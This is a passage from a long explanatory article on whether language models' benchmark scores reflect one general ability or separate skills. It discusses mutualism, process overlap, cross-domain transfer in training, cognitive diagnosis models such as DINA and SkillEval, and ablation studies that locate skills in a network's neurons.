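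The general factor arises because every ability's final level includes a share of the same total. With these settings, the 16 final levels add up to four times the sum of the 16 limits, and each level is proportional to K_i + 0.2 × (K_1 + … + K_16). This produces a correlation of 1.04/2.04, or 0.51, between any two abilities. Raising M only to 0.058 would increase the correlation to 0.8, about the level found among the language models in Zhu's data. Above 0.067, the abilities would grow without bound.

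Under mutualism, two people can have the same overall score for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for language. The theory also implies that abilities start out nearly unrelated and become more strongly correlated as they develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, and the data did not confirm the theory. The general factor strengthened slightly up to about age ten, but much or all of the increase could have come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took.

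Something like mutualism is easy to imagine in language models, since a model that reads better can learn more mathematics from the same textbook. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. After controlling for each one's base model, it inferred a chain of influence from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematics. Influence in that chain runs only one way, whereas in mutualism abilities help each other. The inferred direction also depends on the assumptions of a linear statistical model, because nobody changed one ability to see whether the next one changed.

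### Shared bottlenecks

*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea of overlapping elements but makes some of them much more important. Nearly all mental tests need *executive* processes, such as holding a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Verbal or spatial processes matter only for tests of their own kind. In the version set out by Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, strengths add up within a kind and the kinds then multiply. For a verbal question, for example,

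P(correct) = P(executive part succeeds) × P(verbal part succeeds)

If the executive probability is 0.5 and the verbal probability is 0.9, the person answers correctly 45% of the time. Perfect verbal ability would raise this only to 50%, while raising the executive probability to 0.9 would raise it to 81%. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on every kind of test.

Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes, 50 of them executive and 50 each for verbal, spatial and abstract reasoning. Each verbal or spatial question used about six executive processes and 14 of its own kind, while each reasoning question used about 14 executive processes and six of its own kind. No process was used in every question, yet a model with a general factor at the top fitted the scores very well in all 200 runs. But when they reanalysed three earlier studies of people, only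 one executive measure contributed independently to the general factor, although the theory implies that several should. They attributed most of the discrepancy to problems with how those studies measured executive processes.

An obvious candidate for a bottleneck in language models is giving the answer in a form that the scoring program can read. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 13% to 55% after the first stage of training, in which it imitated worked examples. The paper attributes part of the jump to format, because the original model mostly failed to follow the answer template. A model with this problem does badly on many benchmarks whatever it knows, and fixing it raises many scores at once.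 Of these explanations, a bottleneck fits the missing-piece argument best.

### The deep world and the contingent world

The remaining explanation applies to models but not to people, because it depends on developers designing models to do well on many benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

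Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have a general ability or separate skills that all depend on the same budget. Suppose several companies each divide their budget equally between coding, law and medicine, and spending on one area does nothing for the others. The richest company will have the best model in all three, and the poorest company the worst. The scores will correlate strongly and one factor will fit them, but that factor is the company's budget, not an ability of the model.

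AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Burnham counts the small second dimension in Epoch AI's data, on which Anthropic's models stand out, as slight evidence for the contingent world. He thinks heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries is stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

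He suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test follow the general dimension. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which biases the selection of tests. Both objections apply to the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used, on which scores barely followed the general factor.

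If the general factor were purely contingent, models would still lack any skill that no developer had paid for, however good they became at everything else. One company could then produce the kind of jump that the missing-piece argument describes by funding that skill.

### Differences between models and parts within one

As the invented French and arithmetic models illustrated, two skills can rise together across models while using different neurons within each, or vary independently across models while sharing neurons. Even a part that every skill depends on won't produce a general factor if it works equally well in every model. A car's lights and starter both depend on its battery, but if all the batteries in a car park work equally well, they cause no differences between cars.

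In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. He also writes that models could show the regularity more strongly than people do because companies design each model to beat earlier ones, train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and know the main benchmarks in advance.

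### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer found that the general factor weakened as models improved. If one fixed ability produced the scores, the factor should have stayed about equally strong. The first principal component of scores on five benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven models released in the following six months. Removing the time trend from the scores of all 19 models with complete results also reduced the component's share from 90% to 77%.

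Krakauer's explanation is that companies first built ever larger versions of the same design, then began to specialise in areas such as code or long chains of reasoning. This would favour the contingent world, because the strength of the factor would depend on how similar the companies' plans were.

However, the first component's share could have fallen without any specialisation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the later models had less room to differ. If the spread in their overall ability roughly halved while the variation in their individual strengths and weaknesses stayed the same, the share would fall from 92% to 77%. Seven models per period are too few to tell which explanation is right. Krakauer also reports a larger second component among models released from September 2024 onwards, but he had only four of them, too few to test whether it was real.

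### Training on one domain and testing the others

Training a model on one kind of task and measuring its scores on the others can distinguish between explanations that correlations can't. If all the tasks depend on a single ability, every score would rise. If they depend on separate abilities, only the score on the trained task would rise. If they depend on overlapping elements, scores would also rise on tasks that share elements with the trained one.

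Many recent experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet been trained this way. They trained four versions, each on about 5,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every version on all four domains. In the logic problems, the model had to work out who was lying and who was telling the truth. There were 36 types of puzzle. The table gives the change in score during training, in percentage points.

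| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The maths column looks like the deep world, since training on logic problems improved maths scores almost as much as training on maths problems did. The logic and puzzle columns look much more like the contingent world, where each skill needs its own training. Logic training added 77 points to logic scores but only 3 to puzzle scores, a gap that a single ability can't easily explain.

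Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included a great deal of mathematics, so almost any later training in reasoning elicited mathematical ability it already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar split, in which maths, code and science improved with training on other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training on their own domain. It cites earlier work in which even rewards unrelated to correct answers improved performance in maths. A gain in maths is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a skill in another domain and applied it to maths.

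The science column uses GPQA, which offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at 8 to 11%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on maths or logic raised its score only to about 20%, still below guessing, and all of that gain could come from easing the answer-format bottleneck, with no improvement in science.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games barely improved performance on games but raised scores in algebra by 21.8% and in a group of cognition tasks by 13.1%. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found that further training on puzzles alone raised a seven-billion-parameter model's ceiling on a set of very hard maths problems from 16% to 36%. They attribute the gain to small, reusable reasoning steps that the model learned from puzzles and combined into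 longer chains of computing and checking.

### Shared methods

If tests overlap because they use the same elements, those elements could be the topic of a problem or the method that solves it. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard et al., 2026) compares these two possibilities using 2,000 generated problems, split equally among the four combinations of two topics (probability and combinatorics) and two methods. The methods are finding a quantity that stays the same through every step and counting the same collection in two ways.

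They then trained five models by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained each copy of a model on one group of problems and tested it on the others. For a target such as probability problems solved by counting twice, they compared a copy trained on the same method in combinatorics with a copy trained on the other method in probability. Every group served once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so a group that was better training material overall could not bias the overall average.

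Training on problems that shared the target's method beat training on problems that shared its topic in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average, even though the same-topic problems were worded more like the target. In a second experiment, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, the average advantage was 14.3 points. Same-topic training lowered the scores of one model, a version of Qwen, by 6.3 points on average in the first experiment. However, Goudarzi and colleagues kept a problem only if three AI judges agreed on the method in its solutions, whereas ordinary problems often mix methods. Still, the results suggest that "maths" and "coding" may be poor names for skills, because the abilities that transfer can span subjects.

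### Why training can also do harm

Training a neural network in one domain sometimes lowers its scores in others. This can't happen in Thomson's model, where improving an element can only help the tests that use it. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles often improved maths but made coding worse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported that models trained on maths by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged abilities that had little to do with reasoning.

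Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning on maths can also lower scores on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning on maths lowered Gemma's scores in every other domain. The models' different starting points may explain some of the contrast, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and had less to gain from practice at answering.

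Their explanation is that a model has a stock of strategies, and training on maths changes how often it uses each one. For example, a model might use strategy A on 20% of its attempts at a new task, B on 30% and C on 50%. If maths training leaves only A and B in use, in their old proportions, A's share rises to 20/50, or 40%. The success rate on the new task then doubles if only A works, and falls to zero if only C works, even though the model can still carry out C.

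Cheng and colleagues arrived at this explanation after comparing Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

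The missing-piece argument depends on developers being able to add a skill without damaging the others, and Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the order of training affects this. When they trained their model on science and then on maths, its science score fell by 12.9 points to 25.4%, about the same as guessing. When they trained it on maths first, the science score was 40.8%, slightly better than with science alone. Training on maths, science and logic together gave 40% in science and 95% in logic, each higher than training on that subject alone, but lowered the maths score by about two points. Developers may therefore avoid much of the damage by continuing to train the old skills while adding a new one.

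## Skill-tagged tests: models in which every required skill must be present

*Cognitive diagnosis models* start from a list of skills, whereas factor analysis starts from scores and searches for the dimensions behind them. The analyst states in advance which skills each test question needs, and the statistical model infers which of those skills each test-taker has. Psychologists developed the method for education, where two pupils with the same maths mark may need different help, one with fractions and the other with equations. Its simplest version assumes, like the missing-piece argument, that each skill is either present or absent and that a correct answer needs every skill listed for that question.

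### The Q-matrix and the DINA equation

The analyst records the requirements in a *Q-matrix*, a grid with a row for each question and a column for each skill. An entry of 1 means that the question needs the skill. A very short test for an AI accountant might have this one:

| Question | Reading invoices | Tax rules | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the total from an invoice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
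| 2. State the tax rate on books | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Add up a column of figures | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Work out the tax due on an invoice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard rule for combining skills is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It first checks whether a model has everything that question j needs:

η_j = α_1^(q_j1) × α_2^(q_j2) × … × α_K^(q_jK)

Here α_k is 1 if the model has skill k and 0 if it doesn't, and q_jk is the entry in the Q-matrix. Skills that the question doesn't need drop out, because anything to the power 0 counts as 1. So η_j is 1 if the model has every needed skill, and 0 if even one is missing. The chance of a correct answer, in the notation of *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of students' physics tests, is then

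P(correct) = (1 − s_j)^(η_j) × g_j^(1 − η_j)

The *slip* s_j is the chance that a model with all the required skills still gets the question wrong. The *guess* g_j is the chance that a model without all of them gets it right.

Suppose question 4 has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. A model with all three required skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and a model missing one or more of them answers correctly 20% of the time. Whichever two skills a model gains first, they don't improve its success rate on this question, and the third raises it from 20% to 90%.

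The analyst diagnoses a model by working backwards from its answers. Suppose all four questions have the same slip and guess, and a model gets questions 1 and 3 right and questions 2 and 4 wrong. If it can read invoices and do arithmetic but doesn't know the tax rules, the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.52. If it has all three skills, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.008. If all eight possible combinations of skills were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model lacks only the tax rules is now 64%. The analyst could not tell which skill was missing from the wrong answer to question 4 alone. In real applications, the analyst also has to estimate the slips and guesses from the answers.

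### When one skill can make up for another

DINA is a *conjunctive* model, in which every required skill must be present and none makes up for another. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one skill can offset weakness in another. The usual compensatory models come from *multidimensional item response theory*, which gives each test-taker a level θ on every skill instead of a 0 or a 1:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 + a_3θ_3 + b)))

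Each a is the weight of a skill on this question, and b sets how easy the question is. To compare this model with DINA on question 4, let a skill level of 0 mean lacking the skill and 1 mean having it. If each weight is 1.19 and b is −1.39, the two models agree when none of the required skills are present and when all of them are.

| Skills present | DINA | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20% |
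| any one | 20% | 45% |
| any two | 20% | 73% |
| all three | 90% | 90% |

In the compensatory model, the last skill adds 17 points instead of 70. A network can also reach 90% without that skill, for example with levels of 2, 1 and 0, because only the weighted total of the levels matters.

Item response theory has a conjunctive version too. It computes a separate chance of success for each skill and multiplies them, much as process overlap theory does, so the result is never higher than the lowest chance. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which a pupil cannot do without knowing both fractions and equations.

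It can be hard to tell from test results which rule is correct. Tamano and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which test-takers' answers followed the conjunctive rule, but the compensatory model estimated their skills about as accurately as the correct model did, especially when the skills were highly correlated. This is because the rules' predictions differ most for someone strong in one skill and weak in another, and high correlations make such people rare. Language models' scores are very highly correlated, so most language models provide little evidence about which rule holds.

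The choice still matters for the few test-takers who are good at one skill and bad at another. In another simulation that Tamano and colleagues discuss, the compensatory model substantially underestimated such people's stronger skill. An analysis could therefore fit well on average and still produce wrong skill estimates for a neural network that lacks a single skill.

### Applying DINA to maths problems

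In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (March 2026), Liu, Xu and Gu applied DINA to the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They started with 4,491 models and 1,324 problems and dropped any with less than 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems.

To draft the Q-matrix, they ran each problem and its solution through a program that represents similar texts with similar numbers. They used these numbers to group the problems into 28 clusters and treated each cluster as a skill. The fitting procedure could then change the draft if this better fit the models' answers. For example, the draft tagged a problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve with "range of functions", and the procedure added "solve equations".

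On average, models with every skill a problem required solved it only about half the time, while models lacking at least one still solved it 15% of the time. The skill profiles mostly reflected overall strength, since ranking the models by average mastery gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.96). A few groups of models were uneven across skills. DeepSeek's models, for example, had an average mastery probability of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations.

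Liu and colleagues chose the conjunctive rule because multi-step maths problems seem to need several skills at once. They did not fit a compensatory model for comparison, and their main text gives no prediction accuracy on *held-out* answers, those not used to fit the model. The study assumed that skills are separate and jointly necessary, so its results can't confirm that models have such skills.

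### Rating how much ability a question demands

A Q-matrix of zeros and ones treats a simple sum and a page of algebra as needing the same arithmetic skill. ADeLe, a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), instead rates how much of each ability a question demands. Experts write rubrics describing each level of demand, and a language model applies them to thousands of benchmark questions. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) used this method on 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks, with a scale from 0 to 5. The paper compares the method to recording the height of the bar in a high jump, which is much more useful for predicting an athlete's next jump than the percentage of bars cleared.

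For each ability k that a question demands, they calculate a margin m_k, the system's level minus the level demanded. They combine the margins with a *soft minimum*:

z = α − (1/τ) × log[(1/K) × Σ exp(−τ m_k)]

K is the number of abilities required, α is a constant shared by all questions, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The setting τ controls how much one ability can make up for another. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin.

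If a system has margins of 3, 3 and −3, and α is 0, averaging the margins gives a 73% chance of success, while using only the smallest gives 5%. The soft minimum with τ = 1, the value that Prunty and colleagues used, gives 13%. If the two strong margins doubled to 6, averaging would give 95%, but the soft minimum would still give 13%. Setting τ to 1 is therefore close to letting the weakest ability alone decide the outcome.

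Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 using simulations, not by finding the value that best fitted real answers. They invented 20 systems with known abilities, simulated their answers and checked how well the method recovered the abilities. Averaged over the abilities, the correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.79 with plain averaging and 0.84 with τ = 1. But each simulation used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, so it shows only that the method works if the rule is right. They acknowledge this and leave the test on real tasks to future work. Their main text reports no held-out accuracy.

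With this rule, six systems from Google and OpenAI had similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses across eight abilities. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight). However, the estimates for these three abilities were also the most entangled statistically. The error in each estimate had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.73 with the error in the estimate for some other ability. The analysis could therefore have attributed some of the failures to the wrong weak ability.

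### A hundred skills against a single ability

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest study, covering 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks on maths, science, logic puzzles, mystery stories and following instructions. A language model listed the skills that each question needs, and a clustering program merged the 13,276 different descriptions into 100 skills. A small neural network learns how to combine the skills, rather than assuming that a model must have all of them to succeed. The network is restricted so that more of a skill can never lower the predicted chance of success.

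When its training data included other models' answers to a question, SkillEval predicted 75.6% of held-out answers correctly. A much simpler model, which gave each language model a single ability score, got 78.8%. The simpler model had an advantage because it learned each question's difficulty directly from thousands of answers, while SkillEval estimated difficulty from the question's wording. Using the wording lets SkillEval predict answers to new questions, which the simpler model can't do. On those questions, it was 67.6% accurate, compared with 69.4% for a neural model with 1,024 unnamed dimensions.

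Arda and colleagues tested the method on 200 new language models. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question that a model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so 68% of the time before seeing any of a model's answers, when every model had the same starting profile, and 69% of the time after 7,618 answers. Which questions a model got right therefore depended mostly on how hard they were for models in general. Learning a model's individual skill profile did improve predictions of its benchmark scores, cutting the average error from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

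They also checked whether the named skills add information beyond the benchmarks' own categories. After adjusting for overall accuracy, a model's estimated skill had an average correlation of 0.35 with its accuracy on new questions that needed the skill. The correlation was still 0.22 when they shuffled the skill labels among the questions in each benchmark. With the original labels, it fell to 0.02 when they adjusted for scores on the benchmarks' 38 existing subtasks instead of overall accuracy. The subtask scores therefore already contained most of what the skill estimates measured.

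The profiles helped choose which model should answer a question. Picking the model predicted most likely to answer correctly gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model overall. More than half of this gain came from the maths benchmark, where the strongest model overall did poorly. Switching to the model that ranked highest on the single-ability scale captured most of the maths gain. These results suggest that models have different strengths across broad areas, but they provide little evidence for a hundred separate skills.

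Some of the apparent skills may just be levels of difficulty. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules, while another 115 models had mastered divisibility rules but not dice rolls. A single mathematical ability would produce this pattern if the dice questions were harder. Evidence for separate skills would require many models that had mastered dice rolls but not divisibility rules, and there were only three.

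### Fitting both rules to the same answers

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit conjunctive and compensatory models to the same answers from language models and found that the conjunctive model fit better. They tested 11 openly available language models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 planning questions. Some questions were about which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about what any sequence of actions could ever bring about. The language models answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and in most cases also as agents that kept notes in files.

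| Statistical model | Held-out answers predicted correctly | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, added | 84.7% | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 86.1% | 21,408 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

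However, their compensatory model never had a real chance to win. It gives both abilities the same weight on every question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_1 + θ_2 − d_j)))

where d_j is the question's difficulty. Models with abilities of 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3 all have a total of 4, so they get identical predictions on every question. This is a one-ability model with the ability written as a sum, which is why its accuracy matches the first row. A proper compensatory model would let some questions depend more on one ability and others more on the other. Without that comparison, the results favour two abilities over one but don't show whether the two add or multiply.

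Other results also suggest that the two planning abilities are separate. Larger models were much better at judging immediate actions and their effects, but hardly any better at working out what is reachable in the long run. When Huang and colleagues gave a model a complete list of the reachable situations, its estimated long-run ability rose, but its estimated ability to judge immediate actions did not change. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on one type of long-run question but fell from 54% to 52% on another.

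Arda and colleagues give an example of each rule from their data. One is a puzzle about people trading books, which requires two skills, following a sequence of events and tracking who holds which object. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. A compensatory model that matched the last three figures would predict 56% for models with both, so having both skills seems to bring an extra benefit. But DINA doesn't fit exactly either, because it predicts the same success rate for all three groups that lack at least one skill. The other task is to write a text in Urdu that meets a word limit. Models with only the word-count skill did as well on it as models with both skills (97% and 93%). Because these two examples were chosen from thousands, they show that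 both patterns occur but not how common each is.

G-DINA, a generalised version of DINA, would allow a proper test of DINA's all-skills rule. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* uses G-DINA for physics students because that rule is so restrictive. For a question that needs three skills, DINA allows only two success rates, whereas G-DINA can estimate one for each of the eight combinations of skills. The data would support the all-skills rule if the success rate were near 90% for students with all three skills and near 20% for each of the other seven combinations.

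Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, tested 30 models on 210 accounting questions covering 70 concepts. They write that a correct answer reflects having all the skills a question requires, but their formula adds up the contributions of different skills, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

### Skill labels written by language models

Every result of this kind depends on the Q-matrix. Kuang and colleagues had finance specialists write and label their questions, but this is too slow for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so the larger studies use language models instead.

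The instructions to the labelling model can determine what kinds of skills it finds. Arda and colleagues told their model to avoid general labels such as "logical reasoning" and "problem solving", and any label that would apply to more than 15% of a benchmark's questions. A skill needed for nearly every question could therefore never appear on the list, even if it explained most of the differences between models.

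The labels are also somewhat unstable. Two runs with the same instructions produced lists with an overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. Showing the labelling model a worked solution reduced the overlap to 0.37, and another language model asked to compare the two sets had no overall preference. Three people checked 780 pairs of skills and questions and accepted 84%. They judged only whether the listed skills were necessary, not whether any were missing.

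A missing label can distort a conjunctive model. If question 4 in the accounting test also needs knowledge of a foreign currency, a model without that knowledge will fail the question despite having all three listed skills, and DINA will count the failure as a slip. Missing labels may partly explain why models in the study by Liu and colleagues so often failed problems for which they seemed to have every skill.

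Rating how much of each ability a question demands is no easier. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate every question for 18 abilities, and dropped two abilities because the ratings barely agreed. For the other 16, the correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Many of those abilities tended to occur in the same questions, which made them hard to tell apart, so Prunty and colleagues merged them into eight.

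Even a perfect list of the skills people need for a test might be wrong for a language model. Prunty and colleagues point out that human programmers rely heavily on planning, while a language model may succeed by matching patterns it has seen before. One model might also calculate an answer that another remembers, but the Q-matrix lists the same required skills for both.

### Different lists that fit equally well

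Different lists of skills can fit about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that a list is the right one. When Arda and colleagues repeated their analysis with seven different numbers of skills, from 50 to 500, the method ranked correct answers above wrong ones between 71.6% and 72.1% of the time. When they retrained the method with the same 100 skills, the estimated profiles were very consistent, but this is because the Q-matrix fixes the meaning of each skill in advance. That consistency would not help to choose between that list and another.

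They also trained the method on three of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, where its predictions were no better than chance. Some skills had never appeared in training, but most questions on the instruction-following benchmark used only skills that had. The method still did worse on that benchmark than picking models at random. If the labels described real components shared by many tasks, they should have carried over better to new benchmarks.

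Sometimes the answers cannot determine the list of skills, even in principle. If every question needs either both tax rules and arithmetic or neither, DINA makes identical predictions for models that lack one of the two and models that lack both, so the analyst could replace the pair with a single skill called "tax calculation" and fit the data equally well. Separating the two skills requires questions that need only one of them. Models that are good at only one also help, but they are rare if the two skills nearly always improve together.

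Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that methods like theirs recover the correct Q-matrix as the data grow. One condition is that every possible combination of skills occurs among the models, but their 28 skills have about 268 million combinations and they had 2,765 models. In simulations the method still recovered the Q-matrix well, but the simulated answers followed DINA exactly. In the simulations most like their real data, with 30 skills and 1,000 questions, the method judged about 98% of individual skills correctly but got the whole profile right for only about 60% of models. A profile with a single missing skill could easily be wrong.

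## Ablation: which abilities fail when neurons or attention heads are switched off

Ablation can show whether two skills depend on different parts of a network, because researchers damage one part of a trained model and see which abilities fail. Factor analysis and skill-tagged tests can't show this, because they use only the model's answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely different neurons. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (August, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found separate neurons for languages and for computer code, but none devoted to any academic subject. The two teams divided up abilities, chose neurons and damaged them in different ways, which makes their results easier to reconcile.

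### From pairs of prompts to a grid of damage

In an ablation study, researchers score how much each component of a network matters to each of a set of tasks, switch off the components that score highest for one task, and retest the network on all the tasks. Repeating this for every task fills in the kind of damage grid suggested by Simon's building, where separable skills show up as large losses on the diagonal.

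The most direct way to score a component is *activation patching*. Researchers write a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace one neuron's output with its output on the second. If this makes "is" more likely, that neuron was helping to make the verb plural. The method needs a separate run for every neuron, and the largest model in Han and colleagues' study has about 2.5 million neurons.

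*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once. The score of neuron i is

score_i = (z_i^original − z_i^alternative) × ∂L/∂z_i

Here z_i is the neuron's output on each prompt, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative. The derivative ∂L/∂z_i is how much that preference changes per unit of change in the neuron's output. If a neuron outputs 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", its score is 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb, or if it influences the verb but responds identically to both prompts. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the derivatives for every neuron. The procedure therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, as *AtP* (2024) explains.

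The estimate assumes that a large change in a neuron's output has the same effect per unit as a tiny one. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) checked this for connections between components and found only a weak relation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice the true size. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to curvature in the network's response. The error often comes from a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components produced 80% of the measured error in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects. Attribution scores are best used to pick candidate components,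 which ablation then tests.

Armstrong and colleagues used a simpler score, based only on neuron activity and not on the model's answers. They averaged the size of each neuron's output on text from each domain, then divided each average by the sum of the averages. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 on English, code, Spanish and Chinese has a 60% share for English, while a neuron equally active on all four has a 25% share for each. A high share means that a neuron is more active on that domain than on the others, but the model may not need the neuron there.

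Researchers can also switch a neuron off in several ways. *Zero ablation* sets its output to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many texts. Either value may be unnatural in context, so some of the damage may come from the strange value rather than the loss of the neuron. *Counterfactual ablation* uses the neuron's output on the other prompt of the minimal pair. That value is natural, but it comes from a prompt with a different answer, so it pushes the model towards a mistake.

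### Four domains in six large models

Han and colleagues took their four domains from research on the brain, where each domain engages a different network of regions. They used 46 tasks:

- 8 language tasks, such as making verbs agree and forming plurals of invented words
- 20 formal reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs
- 9 physical reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object floats or sinks
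- 9 social reasoning tasks, such as working out how someone feels after losing a competition.

They tested six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the minimal pairs on which it got both answers right, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60% of the pairs.

For each task, they listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks' lists as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a clustering program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

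For lists of equal length, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%. Two random lists would share only about 0.1%. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks from the same domain rely mostly on different neurons.

Next, Han and colleagues applied counterfactual ablation to the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

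| Neurons damaged | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the headline figure because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. If each domain had equal weight, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points. The evidence for separate social reasoning neurons is the weakest, because the difference between social tasks and the rest was not statistically significant.

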